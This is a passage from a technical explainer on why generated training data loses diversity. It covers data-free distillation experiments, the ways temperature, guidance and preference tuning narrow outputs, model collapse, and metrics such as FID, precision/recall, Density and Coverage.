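| CTScan (384) | 0.1058 | 0.2248 | 0.1601 | 0.1649 | 0.2091 | 0.1593 |
| Indoorloc (520) | 0.0847 | 0.1050 | 0.1034 | 0.0944 | 0.1629 | 0.0957 |
| Mv (10) | 0.0236 | 0.0250 | 0.0255 | 0.0252 | 0.0428 | 0.0284 |
| Pole (26) | 0.1549 | 0.2893 | 0.2748 | 0.2836 | 0.3484 | 0.3523 |
| Puma32h (32) | 0.2589 | 0.2474 | 0.2499 | 0.2464 | 0.2686 | 0.2460 |

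When mixed with random draws, the moved points beat random draws alone on six of the seven datasets and the generator on five. With a 50-unit student, they beat random draws on all seven. But many of the differences are tiny, and for the 25-unit student, the improvement over random draws clearly exceeds the reported margins only on CTScan and Indoorloc. These are the only datasets with hundreds of features, where independent random draws are least likely to resemble real records.

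Leaving out the random draws had a larger effect. The generator's error rose on every dataset, from 0.103 to 0.163 on Indoorloc. On six of the seven datasets, it was then higher than the error from random draws alone. The moved points' error on Indoorloc rose only from 0.094 to 0.096. This fits the nearest-point argument, since random draws would fill the gaps left by the generator's clustered points.

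The results on Pole fit less well. The moved points alone gave an error of 0.352, worse than random draws (0.289) and about the same as the generator alone (0.348). With a 50-unit student, the generator alone (0.209) did better than random draws (0.216) or moved points alone (0.232).

### Digits and proteins

Zhou and Chiam also tested handwritten digits, using convolutional networks that output the digit's value as a number. An answer of 2.9 for a 3 counts as an error of 0.1. For the random images, they drew each pixel from a normal distribution with that pixel's mean and spread in the real data. The average error was 1.554 for the student trained on random images, 2.422 for the one trained on the generator's images and 1.179 for the one trained on moved images. Always answering 4.5 would give an error of about 2.5, so the generator's student had learned almost nothing. Even the best student's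 error was far above the teacher's, which was 0.157.

The results for the moved images depended partly on an extra term in the loss. Zhou and Chiam picked random whole numbers from 0 to 9 and penalised images for which the teacher's answer was far from the chosen number. They gave this penalty a weight of 1 and the disagreement a weight of one millionth. The images therefore moved mainly towards inputs that the teacher would classify as a variety of digits, and a histogram for a batch of 50 images showed that this method produced the most varied answers. The result supports spreading examples across the possible answers more than it supports seeking disagreement.

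In the last experiment, the teacher was a support vector machine that predicted a protein's solubility from the proportions of its 20 amino acids. The researchers treated it as a black box, with no access to its gradients. To find inputs on which the student and teacher disagreed, they used differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate inputs and keeps the better ones. The student's error fell from 0.287 with random draws to 0.267 with this search, a little over half the way to the teacher's 0.250. The researchers could not compare these results with a generator's, because training a generator requires the teacher's gradients. The bound on movement does not cover this kind of search either.

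None of these experiments was strictly data-free. The pixel and amino-acid averages came from real data, and in the tabular experiments the researchers used real validation data to choose the best version of each student. A developer with no real data would have to guess the averages and decide when to stop training without a reliable test.

### Does spread explain the results?

Zhou and Chiam judged spread by eye, from plots that can show clusters and gaps absent from the data. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Zhou and Chiam drew their random inputs from the same kind of distribution, in more dimensions. The plots were almost identical from run to run, yet they showed dense and sparse areas that were not real features of the distribution.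 On another dataset, the number of visible clusters changed between runs.

In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) show a similar problem with t-SNE, a related method. They scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat square, and t-SNE drew them as clumps with gaps between them. To detect such gaps, their Gap Index divides a plot into triangles with data points at the corners. It then compares each triangle's share of the total area with its share in the original space, so a gap the projection created shows up as a stretched triangle. But they warn that with many dimensions the original triangles can all have similar areas, which would make the index less useful for data like Indoorloc.

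The generator's points may well have been as clustered as they looked, especially since its students did so badly without random draws. But the plots cannot show how much of the real data the points failed to cover. Measuring the distance in the original features from each real point to the nearest generated one would have tested this more directly.

The methods also differed in how hard their inputs were, meaning how much the student disagreed on them with the network it was copying. On Indoorloc, the generator's inputs tended to produce less disagreement than the moved points early in training and more later. With a squared loss, an input's effect on the student's weights grows in proportion to the disagreement, so a few extreme inputs can dominate an update. A small student that fits them may get worse on ordinary inputs, even if the extreme ones are well spread. Zhou and Chiam did not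 vary clustering, straying and difficulty separately. Adding random draws changes all three at once, because it fills gaps, dilutes stray points and makes the average input easier.

For the 25-unit student, the generator also beat the moved points on CTScan and Pole when each method's points were mixed with random draws. This may be because the random draws already gave enough coverage for the generator to concentrate on difficult inputs without doing much harm.

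### Later methods that measure or enforce spread

Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, also move random starting points without a generator, but they move images towards high teacher confidence in a chosen class. They estimate gradients from the teacher's outputs alone and allow up to 2,000 steps. A bound like Zhou and Chiam's would be uninformative here, because even steps of length 0.1 could add up to 200, while opposite corners of the space of small colour images are only 55 apart. Moving the images further seems to help when they start as noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, student accuracy was 82.45% when the images were moved until the teacher was 60% confident, and 87.97% when the threshold was 99.9%. Increasing the number of images from 40,000 to 200,000 raised accuracy to 91.32%. They did not measure spread or compare their method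 with generators, and they reported each student's best score on the real test set, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

Image generators still tend to favour some classes. In *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a generator trained against a CIFAR-10 teacher made fairly recognisable birds and frogs, but its images of weaker classes remained abstract noise. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the generator a class label along with the input noise. The developer can then request every class, but this does not ensure variety within a class. Lyu and colleagues mix frequency patterns from different classes inside the generator. This increased variety, but quality fluctuated during training, so they added a second task to stabilise it. They attribute the instability partly to a conflict between the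 flat distribution that diversity needs and the sharp one that helps a student learn.

*TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026), a classification method, is the closest successor for tabular data. It divides each feature into eight ranges, chosen so that the teacher's predictions are similar within each one. Any two features then have 64 combinations of ranges, and a dataset with 14 features has 5,824 across all its pairs. The generator's loss rewards filling these combinations evenly as well as finding disagreement between student and teacher, so it encourages variety, which Kang and Kang's formula does not. In 14 of the 16 pairings of four datasets with four kinds of teacher, the student agreed with its teacher more often than the students of five rival methods did.

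Agreement also rose with the share of combinations visited, but both would be expected to rise during training, so coverage did not necessarily cause the improvement. The measure also counts combinations that may never occur in real records. Pereira and colleagues did not test the generator without its diversity reward, but they did replace the learned bins with bins of equal width. On a dataset of personal incomes, this change reduced agreement with a tree-based teacher from 81% to 42%. That is below the 50% expected from flipping a coin, which suggests that training failed. On a mushroom dataset, agreement barely changed. Covering the bins evenly seems to be useful only if the bins reflect distinctions that affect the teacher's predictions.

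*PRISM* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured fidelity and coverage, under the names precision and recall, against real photographs from 100 classes. NAYER trains a generator against the teacher, while GenQ and PRISM use a pretrained text-to-image model.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAYER | 96.7 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| GenQ | 73.5 | 60.8 | 80.1 |
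| PRISM | 81.6 | 66.0 | 83.5 |

The method with the highest precision produced the least accurate student, and accuracy rose with recall. But there are only three methods, and the two with better recall also used an image model pretrained on a large collection of real pictures. They are data-free only in the sense that they do not use the teacher's own training set.

PRISM has two parts, which He and colleagues tested separately. A language model writes varied prompts to improve recall, and the teacher steers images towards its own training distribution to improve precision. The varied prompts alone raised student accuracy from 77.9% to 82.9%, steering alone raised it to about 83%, and the two together raised it to 83.5%. Each part alone therefore gave most of the combined gain. He and colleagues report only accuracy for each part alone, so the prompts may also have improved precision, or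 the steering may also have improved recall.

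## Why generators concentrate on typical examples

The generator whose outputs bunched up in Zhou and Chiam's plots was trained without real data, and no term in its loss rewarded variety. Generators trained on real photographs or text have varied examples to learn from, but they also produce the most common or most recognisable kinds too often. This happens partly because of how developers train generators and partly because of how they use them.

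### Training that rewards realism alone

A *generative adversarial network* consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into a picture. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the generator to raise that estimate for its own pictures. The discriminator scores each picture independently of the others in the batch.

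Suppose the discriminator gives convincing deer a score of 0.6 and convincing otters 0.5. The generator can raise its average score by producing only deer. Once most deer are fake, the discriminator learns to give them lower scores, and the generator may switch to otters. In theory, training settles when the generated pictures match the real distribution, because the discriminator can penalise any species that appears too often. But in practice the generator may keep switching between species without ever producing all ten.

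Language models are first trained with a loss that penalizes omissions. The loss on each real example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If otters make up 10% of the real data and the model gives them no probability, the loss is infinite. Averaging over generated examples instead makes the penalty for this omission small. A generator that leaves out the otters and keeps everything else in proportion makes each remaining example 1/0.9 times too common, and the logarithm of that ratio is only 0.105. The two averages correspond to the two directions of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions.

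Diffusion models, which now produce most synthetic pictures, learn to remove noise from real ones. Every real picture therefore contributes to their loss, but the models still leave gaps. Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, found the closest training image for each of 50,000 generated images. They used the number of repeated matches to estimate what share of the training images an unlimited supply of generated images would match, and corrected the estimate for how real photographs score on the same test. The best ImageNet model reached 77%, and the smallest model in the same family reached 46%.

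### Low temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs it draws one. The *temperature* *T* changes the probabilities before the draw:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At *T* = 1 nothing changes. As *T* approaches 0, the program always picks the likeliest option.

Suppose a generator chooses between two kinds of example in a single draw, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.81 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.82, gives 98.8% and 1.2%. The chance that 100 draws all miss the rarer kind is then (0.81/0.82)^100, or about 29%.

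| Temperature | Share of the rarer kind | Chance that 100 draws miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 94% |

The losses multiply when an example depends on several unusual choices. In a story, an unusual setting, hero and ending might each have a 10% chance of being drawn. At a temperature of 1, one story in 1,000 would have all three. At 0.5, about one in 550,000 would.

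Many programs also apply a *top-p* cut-off, which keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the rest. With *p* = 0.9, the rarer kind in this example is never generated. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 to generate training answers from twelve language models.

Developers accept this loss because unlikely options include most of the mistakes. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase the rarer kind's share to 25%, well above its true share, and would also make every misspelling and faulty step more likely.

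### Guidance in image models

Image models have a similar control. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps, predicting at each step what part of the picture is noise. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced a method that makes this prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(no prompt) + *s* × (ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt))

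At *s* = 1 the model simply follows the prompt. At larger values it samples approximately from a distribution proportional to *p*(*x*) × *p*(*c*|*x*)^*s*, where *p*(*x*) is how common picture *x* is and *p*(*c*|*x*) is the probability that prompt *c* describes it. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to explain why guidance suppresses rarer modes.

Suppose that without extra guidance (*s* = 1), half the pictures for the prompt "otter" are clear portraits and half show a distant animal in dark water. The probability that "otter" describes the picture is 0.9 for a portrait and 0.3 for a distant animal, so each unit added to *s* triples the ratio of portraits to distant otters. At *s* = 2, the shares are 75% and 25%. At *s* = 7.5, a common setting for the image generator Stable Diffusion, only about one picture in 1,260 shows a distant otter. Each picture is still fine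 on its own, and the portraits match the prompt better than the distant otters they replaced.

Real models follow the formula only roughly, but measurements also show diversity falling as the guidance scale rises. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the scale of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5, and both diversity and recall, a measure of coverage, fell. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) trained classifiers with images generated at scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 for 90 ImageNet classes. The lowest scale produced the most accurate classifier. On the classes with the fewest real examples, its accuracy was almost 10 percentage points higher than with a scale of 10.

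Benchmarks can encourage some loss of diversity. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) used an earlier form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers image generation. Its models scored best on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones, when the classifier reduced diversity.

### Tuning on human preferences

Chatbots can be repetitive even when several answers are equally good. The slides for *SimpleStrat* report that a language model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times in 100. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even choice among options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases the log-odds for one option exceeded 14, or more than a million to one. A temperature of 2 would halve log-odds of 14 to 7, which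 still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1, so sampling settings are not the main cause here.

Much of this narrowness seems to come from the training that turns a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from example answers. They then often tune it on preferences, using comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. In the standard formulation, this second stage maximises an estimated reward *r* minus β times the KL divergence from the model before tuning. The solution is

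π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where π_ref(*y*) is the earlier model's probability of giving answer *y*.

Preference tuning can make a model give one answer almost every time, even when only a modest majority of annotators prefer it. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60% of annotators prefer the first. In the usual model of such choices, their rewards differ by ln(60/40), or 0.405. If β, the weight on the KL term, is 0.1, a common value, the tuned model's odds of giving the first answer are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so it gives that answer 98.3% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that tuned models over-represent majority preferences in this way, and attributes the effect to the KL term. That term averages over the tuned model's own answers, so dropping a kind of answer with a 10% share adds only 0.105 to the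 divergence.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another mechanism, called *typicality bias*. The paper examines 6,874 pairs of answers from a preference dataset, where the two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct. Annotators tended to rate as more helpful whichever answer had the higher probability under a base model. If this bias adds α log π_ref(*y*) to the reward, then among equally good answers the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(*y*)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β. This is the temperature formula with *T* = 1/γ. If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and a 90/10 split between two answers again becomes 98.8/1.2.

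Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but they fitted it to the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. So their estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it narrows a model in training.

They also measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. The larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning, but preference tuning roughly halved the remaining diversity.

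*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared the stages of post-training in the Olmo 3 models, whose developers have released their training data and intermediate versions. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero line skipped fine-tuning and preference tuning and used only reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers that meet a goal such as passing a test. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

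| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | RL | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because training on the two teachers' answers had already left Think with little diversity. The data used for fine-tuning may therefore determine which stage removes the diversity, which would help explain why studies disagree. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

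Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and 57–64% on mathematics, but less than 10% on one of the coding tests. In story writing, the Think model's wording became more varied, with a diversity score that rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories became more similar in meaning, with the average distance between embeddings falling from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model used as a judge still chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who judges examples one by one would probably pick the narrower generator.

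### One prompt, many examples

A developer who sends the same prompt 1,000 times gets 1,000 independent draws from one distribution. The model has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't avoid repeating them. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", three attempts all opened with a woman named Elara vanishing and her side of the bed left cold. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used a task in which models list words that are as unrelated as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words for all three model families tested.

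In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in models' answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They sampled 25 models 50 times each per request, at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. The average similarity between different models' answers was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82. Combining several models may therefore add less variety than a developer would expect.

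These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one prompt should be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is too low. They found that even when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess repetition remains. Neither group collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know how much of this repetition is specific to language models.

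Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the earlier study's claim that metaphors about time form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In their own sample of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and 36 other comparisons appeared less often. A training set made this way would include many metaphors but badly over-represent the river.

Such repetition may also make the data less useful for training. Zhang and colleagues had two language models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems each by sending the same request repeatedly. A third model wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on each set. Five of the six fine-tuned models were less accurate than before fine-tuning, and average accuracy fell from 32.8% to 30.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to a lack of variety, but they did not control for the difficulty of the problems,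 so repetition may not be the only cause.

### Newer image generators, worse training data

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen image generators and found that their pictures differed widely in how useful they were for training. Each generator made 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as the prompt. The researchers trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on each generator's pictures and tested it on real photographs and on more pictures from the same generator.

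| Source of training pictures | Year | Accuracy on real photographs (%) | Accuracy on the generator's own pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
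| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The oldest generator gave the best result and the newest the worst, but the decline was uneven. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both 2.1 and SDXL. SDXL-Turbo, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux-schnell, which are *distilled* to make a picture in far fewer steps, each did worse than the corresponding full model. A smaller test of object detection showed the same decline, with an average precision of 20.2 for real photographs, 11.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 for Qwen-Image.

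The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures was right on 97.9% of new pictures from Qwen-Image, so poor training does not explain the low scores. Classifiers trained on real photographs also recognised the synthetic pictures fairly well, so most individual pictures were good enough to identify. But the classifiers trained on synthetic pictures did not learn from them how varied real objects look.

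Two measures of how the generated images were distributed, coverage and *density*, support this reading. Density reflects how heavily generated images crowd around real ones. Many of the generators that gave poor results had low coverage but high density, which indicates bunching. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both, which indicates a shift away from real photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues set the guidance scale to 2.0, so the heavy guidance that many image tools apply by default did not cause these results. But the generators differ in size, training data and tuning, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

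More detailed prompts helped considerably. The researchers had a language model caption each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then added the caption to the class name. Coverage and accuracy rose, especially for generators that had done badly with class names alone. (The paper is inconsistent about whether density rose or fell.) With these prompts, newer generators did improve on older ones. The variety of captions also mattered. Generators that did well with captions lost more than the others when the researchers used only 100 captions per class and made five pictures from each. The captions carried over the variety of the real photographs they described, so a developer without real photographs would have to find that variety elsewhere.

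Even with captions, the pictures were worse training data than real photographs, partly because of their fine detail. To test this, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture. They trained others to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which show texture but almost no shape. The gap between real and synthetic training data was smaller than usual for depth maps and larger for patches. When they filtered the images, the gap was also larger with only fine detail (high spatial frequencies) than with only broad shading. Captions improved the results for shape and broad shading but made little difference for texture or fine detail.

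Some detail is lost because most of these generators work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. When the researchers compressed and expanded real photographs without generating anything, accuracy dropped from 73.0% to about 70%. When the images contained only fine detail, it dropped from 51.6% to about 37%. The compressors from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux all had nearly the same effect, so compression explains part of the gap to real photographs but not why newer generators do worse. Better coverage alone would therefore not make generated images as useful as real ones.

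### Training on a model's own output

Generated text and images often end up in the training data for later models, so any narrowing compounds. Suppose each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, but the developer always samples from it at a temperature of 0.5. A kind of example with a 10% share falls to about 1.2% after one round and 0.015% after two.

Chance can remove rare kinds of example even without a low temperature. If a kind has a 1% share and the next model trains on 100 random examples, there is a 37% chance that none are of that kind. Once a kind is missing from the data, later models have no examples to learn it from. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In the early stage, models lose the tails of the distribution, where the rare examples are. Later, they confuse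 different modes, and their output ends up bearing little resemblance to the original data.

When models are trained repeatedly on generated data, the outcome depends heavily on whether the real data is kept. If each generation's output completely replaces the previous training set, theory predicts that the variance of the learned distribution will shrink towards zero, as *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. Other researchers have argued that accumulation only delays collapse, according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025).

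Both sides can be right under different assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical conditions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided the samples are large enough for the number of rounds. It also constructs cases that break those conditions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast. Some of the disagreement also comes from definitions. *Position* (2025) points out that one influential paper defines collapse as losing the tails or mixing up the modes, but presents a result about rising average error.

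Recent papers study how much real data is enough in particular cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to estimate the probability of losing a rare mode within a set number of rounds, when each round combines fixed amounts of fresh real data and the previous model's output. Retraining can also make output broader, which damages fidelity more than coverage. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a distribution gradually spread out as errors built up when only 10% of each round's data was fresh and real.

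Many developers train on generated data only once, and one round may do little further harm. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers to the same set of questions from three sources: the model itself, a group of four models, and people. They measured how predictable the fine-tuned model's answers were to the original model using *perplexity*, which is 1 for completely predictable text and higher for more surprising text. The average was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on the model's own answers, 1.38 after training on the four models' answers and 2.68 after training on human answers. High perplexity can reflect clumsy writing as well as variety. But if variety accounts for most of the difference, one round of self-training narrowed the model's answers only slightly compared with how narrow they already were.

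## Measuring fidelity and coverage against real data

Narrowing is visible only across a whole batch, so a developer has to compare the batch, not single points, with real data. Researchers have proposed many scores for fidelity and coverage, including the Density and Coverage scores that Adamkiewicz and colleagues used to compare image generators. The scores often disagree, and each of them fails in some simple cases where the right answer is known.

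### What a single number hides

The most widely used score for generated images is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into an embedding. FID treats the real embeddings as one normal distribution and the generated embeddings as another, and compares the two:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average real and generated embeddings. The covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the numbers in the embeddings vary, separately and together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. If each embedding were a single number with standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

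Generators with different faults can have the same FID. Suppose the real embeddings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 rarely reaches the edges of the real data, while one with the same mean and standard deviation 1.5 reaches the edges but also puts many points beyond them. Both have an FID of 0.25, as does a generator with the right standard deviation whose mean is off by 0.5. These faults need different remedies, since filtering would help the wide generator but not the narrow one.

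An FID of 0 doesn't guarantee that generated data matches real data, because FID compares only the means and covariances of their features. For example, if real points form two equal, tight clusters at −1 and 1, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would place many points in the empty space between them.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) show in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that likelihood, a single-number score, can fail to reflect a loss of coverage. They restricted a model of handwritten digits to the central part of its range, and its average negative log-likelihood hardly moved, from 41.4 to 40.2. Measured separately, fidelity stayed nearly the same (0.208 before, 0.205 after), while coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291.

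### Precision and recall

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues proposed separate scores in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018). *Precision* is the probability that a random generated example falls within the support of the real distribution. *Recall* is the probability that a random real example falls within the support of the generated distribution. Their method produced a curve of values and relied on a clustering algorithm whose result depends on where it starts.

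Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues replaced the curve with two numbers in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). Their method estimates each support from distances between neighbours:

1. Embed *N* real examples *x*ᵢ and *M* generated examples *y*ⱼ.
2. Around each real point, draw a ball that just reaches its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. Call the radius *r*ₖ(*x*ᵢ).
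3. Treat the union of these balls as the real support, and count the generated points inside it.
4. Draw balls around the generated points in the same way, and count the real points inside those.

In symbols,

precision = (1/*M*) × #{*y*ⱼ : ‖*y*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ‖ ≤ *r*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) for some *x*ᵢ}

recall = (1/*N*) × #{*x*ᵢ : ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖ ≤ *r*ₖ(*y*ⱼ) for some *y*ⱼ}

where # means "the number of". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used *k* = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind. A larger *k* makes every ball bigger and so tends to raise both scores.

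Suppose the real points are the whole numbers from 0 to 9 and *k* = 1. Each real point's nearest neighbour is 1 away, so the ball around each real point has radius 1. The table gives scores for three sets of ten generated points. The next part defines two of these scores, Density and Coverage.

| Generated points | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
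| 0.5, 1.5, … 9.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.5, 3.5, … 27.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Precision gives sensible results here, since all ten copies of 4.5 are realistic and only four points of the widest set (0.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5) fall near real data. But the widest set also gets perfect recall, although it has no point within 1 of the real points 2, 5 and 8. Its points are 3 apart, so their balls have radius 3 and cover every real point. A generator can therefore raise its recall by scattering its output, which enlarges the balls.

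Naeem and colleagues saw this happen with images. When they added a generator's most atypical outputs to its ordinary ones, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and more than 15% for bedrooms. Precision has a similar weakness, because a single real outlier has a very large ball, and any generated point inside it counts as realistic.

There is no simple formula for the precision and recall a perfect generator should score. When Naeem and colleagues drew real and generated points from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, they measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. Someone who expected a precision of 1 would wrongly conclude that about a third of the output was bad.

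### Density and Coverage

Naeem and colleagues' own scores use only the balls around real points:

Density = (1/(*kM*)) × Σⱼ #{*x*ᵢ : ‖*y*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ‖ ≤ *r*ₖ(*x*ᵢ)}

Coverage = (1/*N*) × #{*x*ᵢ : ‖*y*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ‖ ≤ *r*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) for some *y*ⱼ}

Density measures fidelity by counting how many balls around real points contain each generated point, then dividing by *k*. An outlier's ball therefore adds only 1/*k* to a point's score. In the example, 4.5 lies in the balls around 4 and 5, which gives a Density of 2. Density can exceed 1 when generated points crowd into a dense part of the real data.

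Coverage is the share of real points with at least one generated point in their ball. The ten copies of 4.5 cover only two of the ten real points. The widest set covers seven, and its stray points can't inflate the score because they don't affect the size of the real points' balls. In the experiment with atypical images, Coverage rose by less than 2%.

Both scores have a known expected value when the two distributions are identical. For Density it is exactly 1. For Coverage, take one real point and rank all the other points, real and generated, by their distance from it. The point goes uncovered only if its *k* nearest neighbours are all real. If the two sets are large and equal in size, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so the chance of this is about 1/2^*k*, and

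expected Coverage ≈ 1 − 1/2^*k*.

A perfect generator's expected Coverage does not depend on the type of data or the number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues wanted such a generator to score above 0.95, which requires *k* = 5 (expected Coverage 0.969), and they recommend using 10,000 real and 10,000 generated examples. With *k* = 1 and only ten points in each set, the exact formula gives 0.53. The evenly spaced set in the table scores 1, so it covers the real points better than ten new real draws usually would.

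By the same reasoning, Coverage can stay high even when much of the output is useless. Suppose a share *s* of the generated points are perfect and the rest are far from any real data. With equal numbers of real and generated points, expected Coverage is about 1 − 1/(1 + *s*)^*k*. For *k* = 5, that is 0.87 when half the output is useless, 0.60 when four-fifths is and 0.38 when nine-tenths is. A developer can also raise the score by generating more points. Ten thousand pictures, a tenth of them good, have the same expected Coverage as 1,000 good ones. That is fair for training data, since the larger batch covers the same parts of the real distribution, but a comparison between generators should use equal numbers of points.

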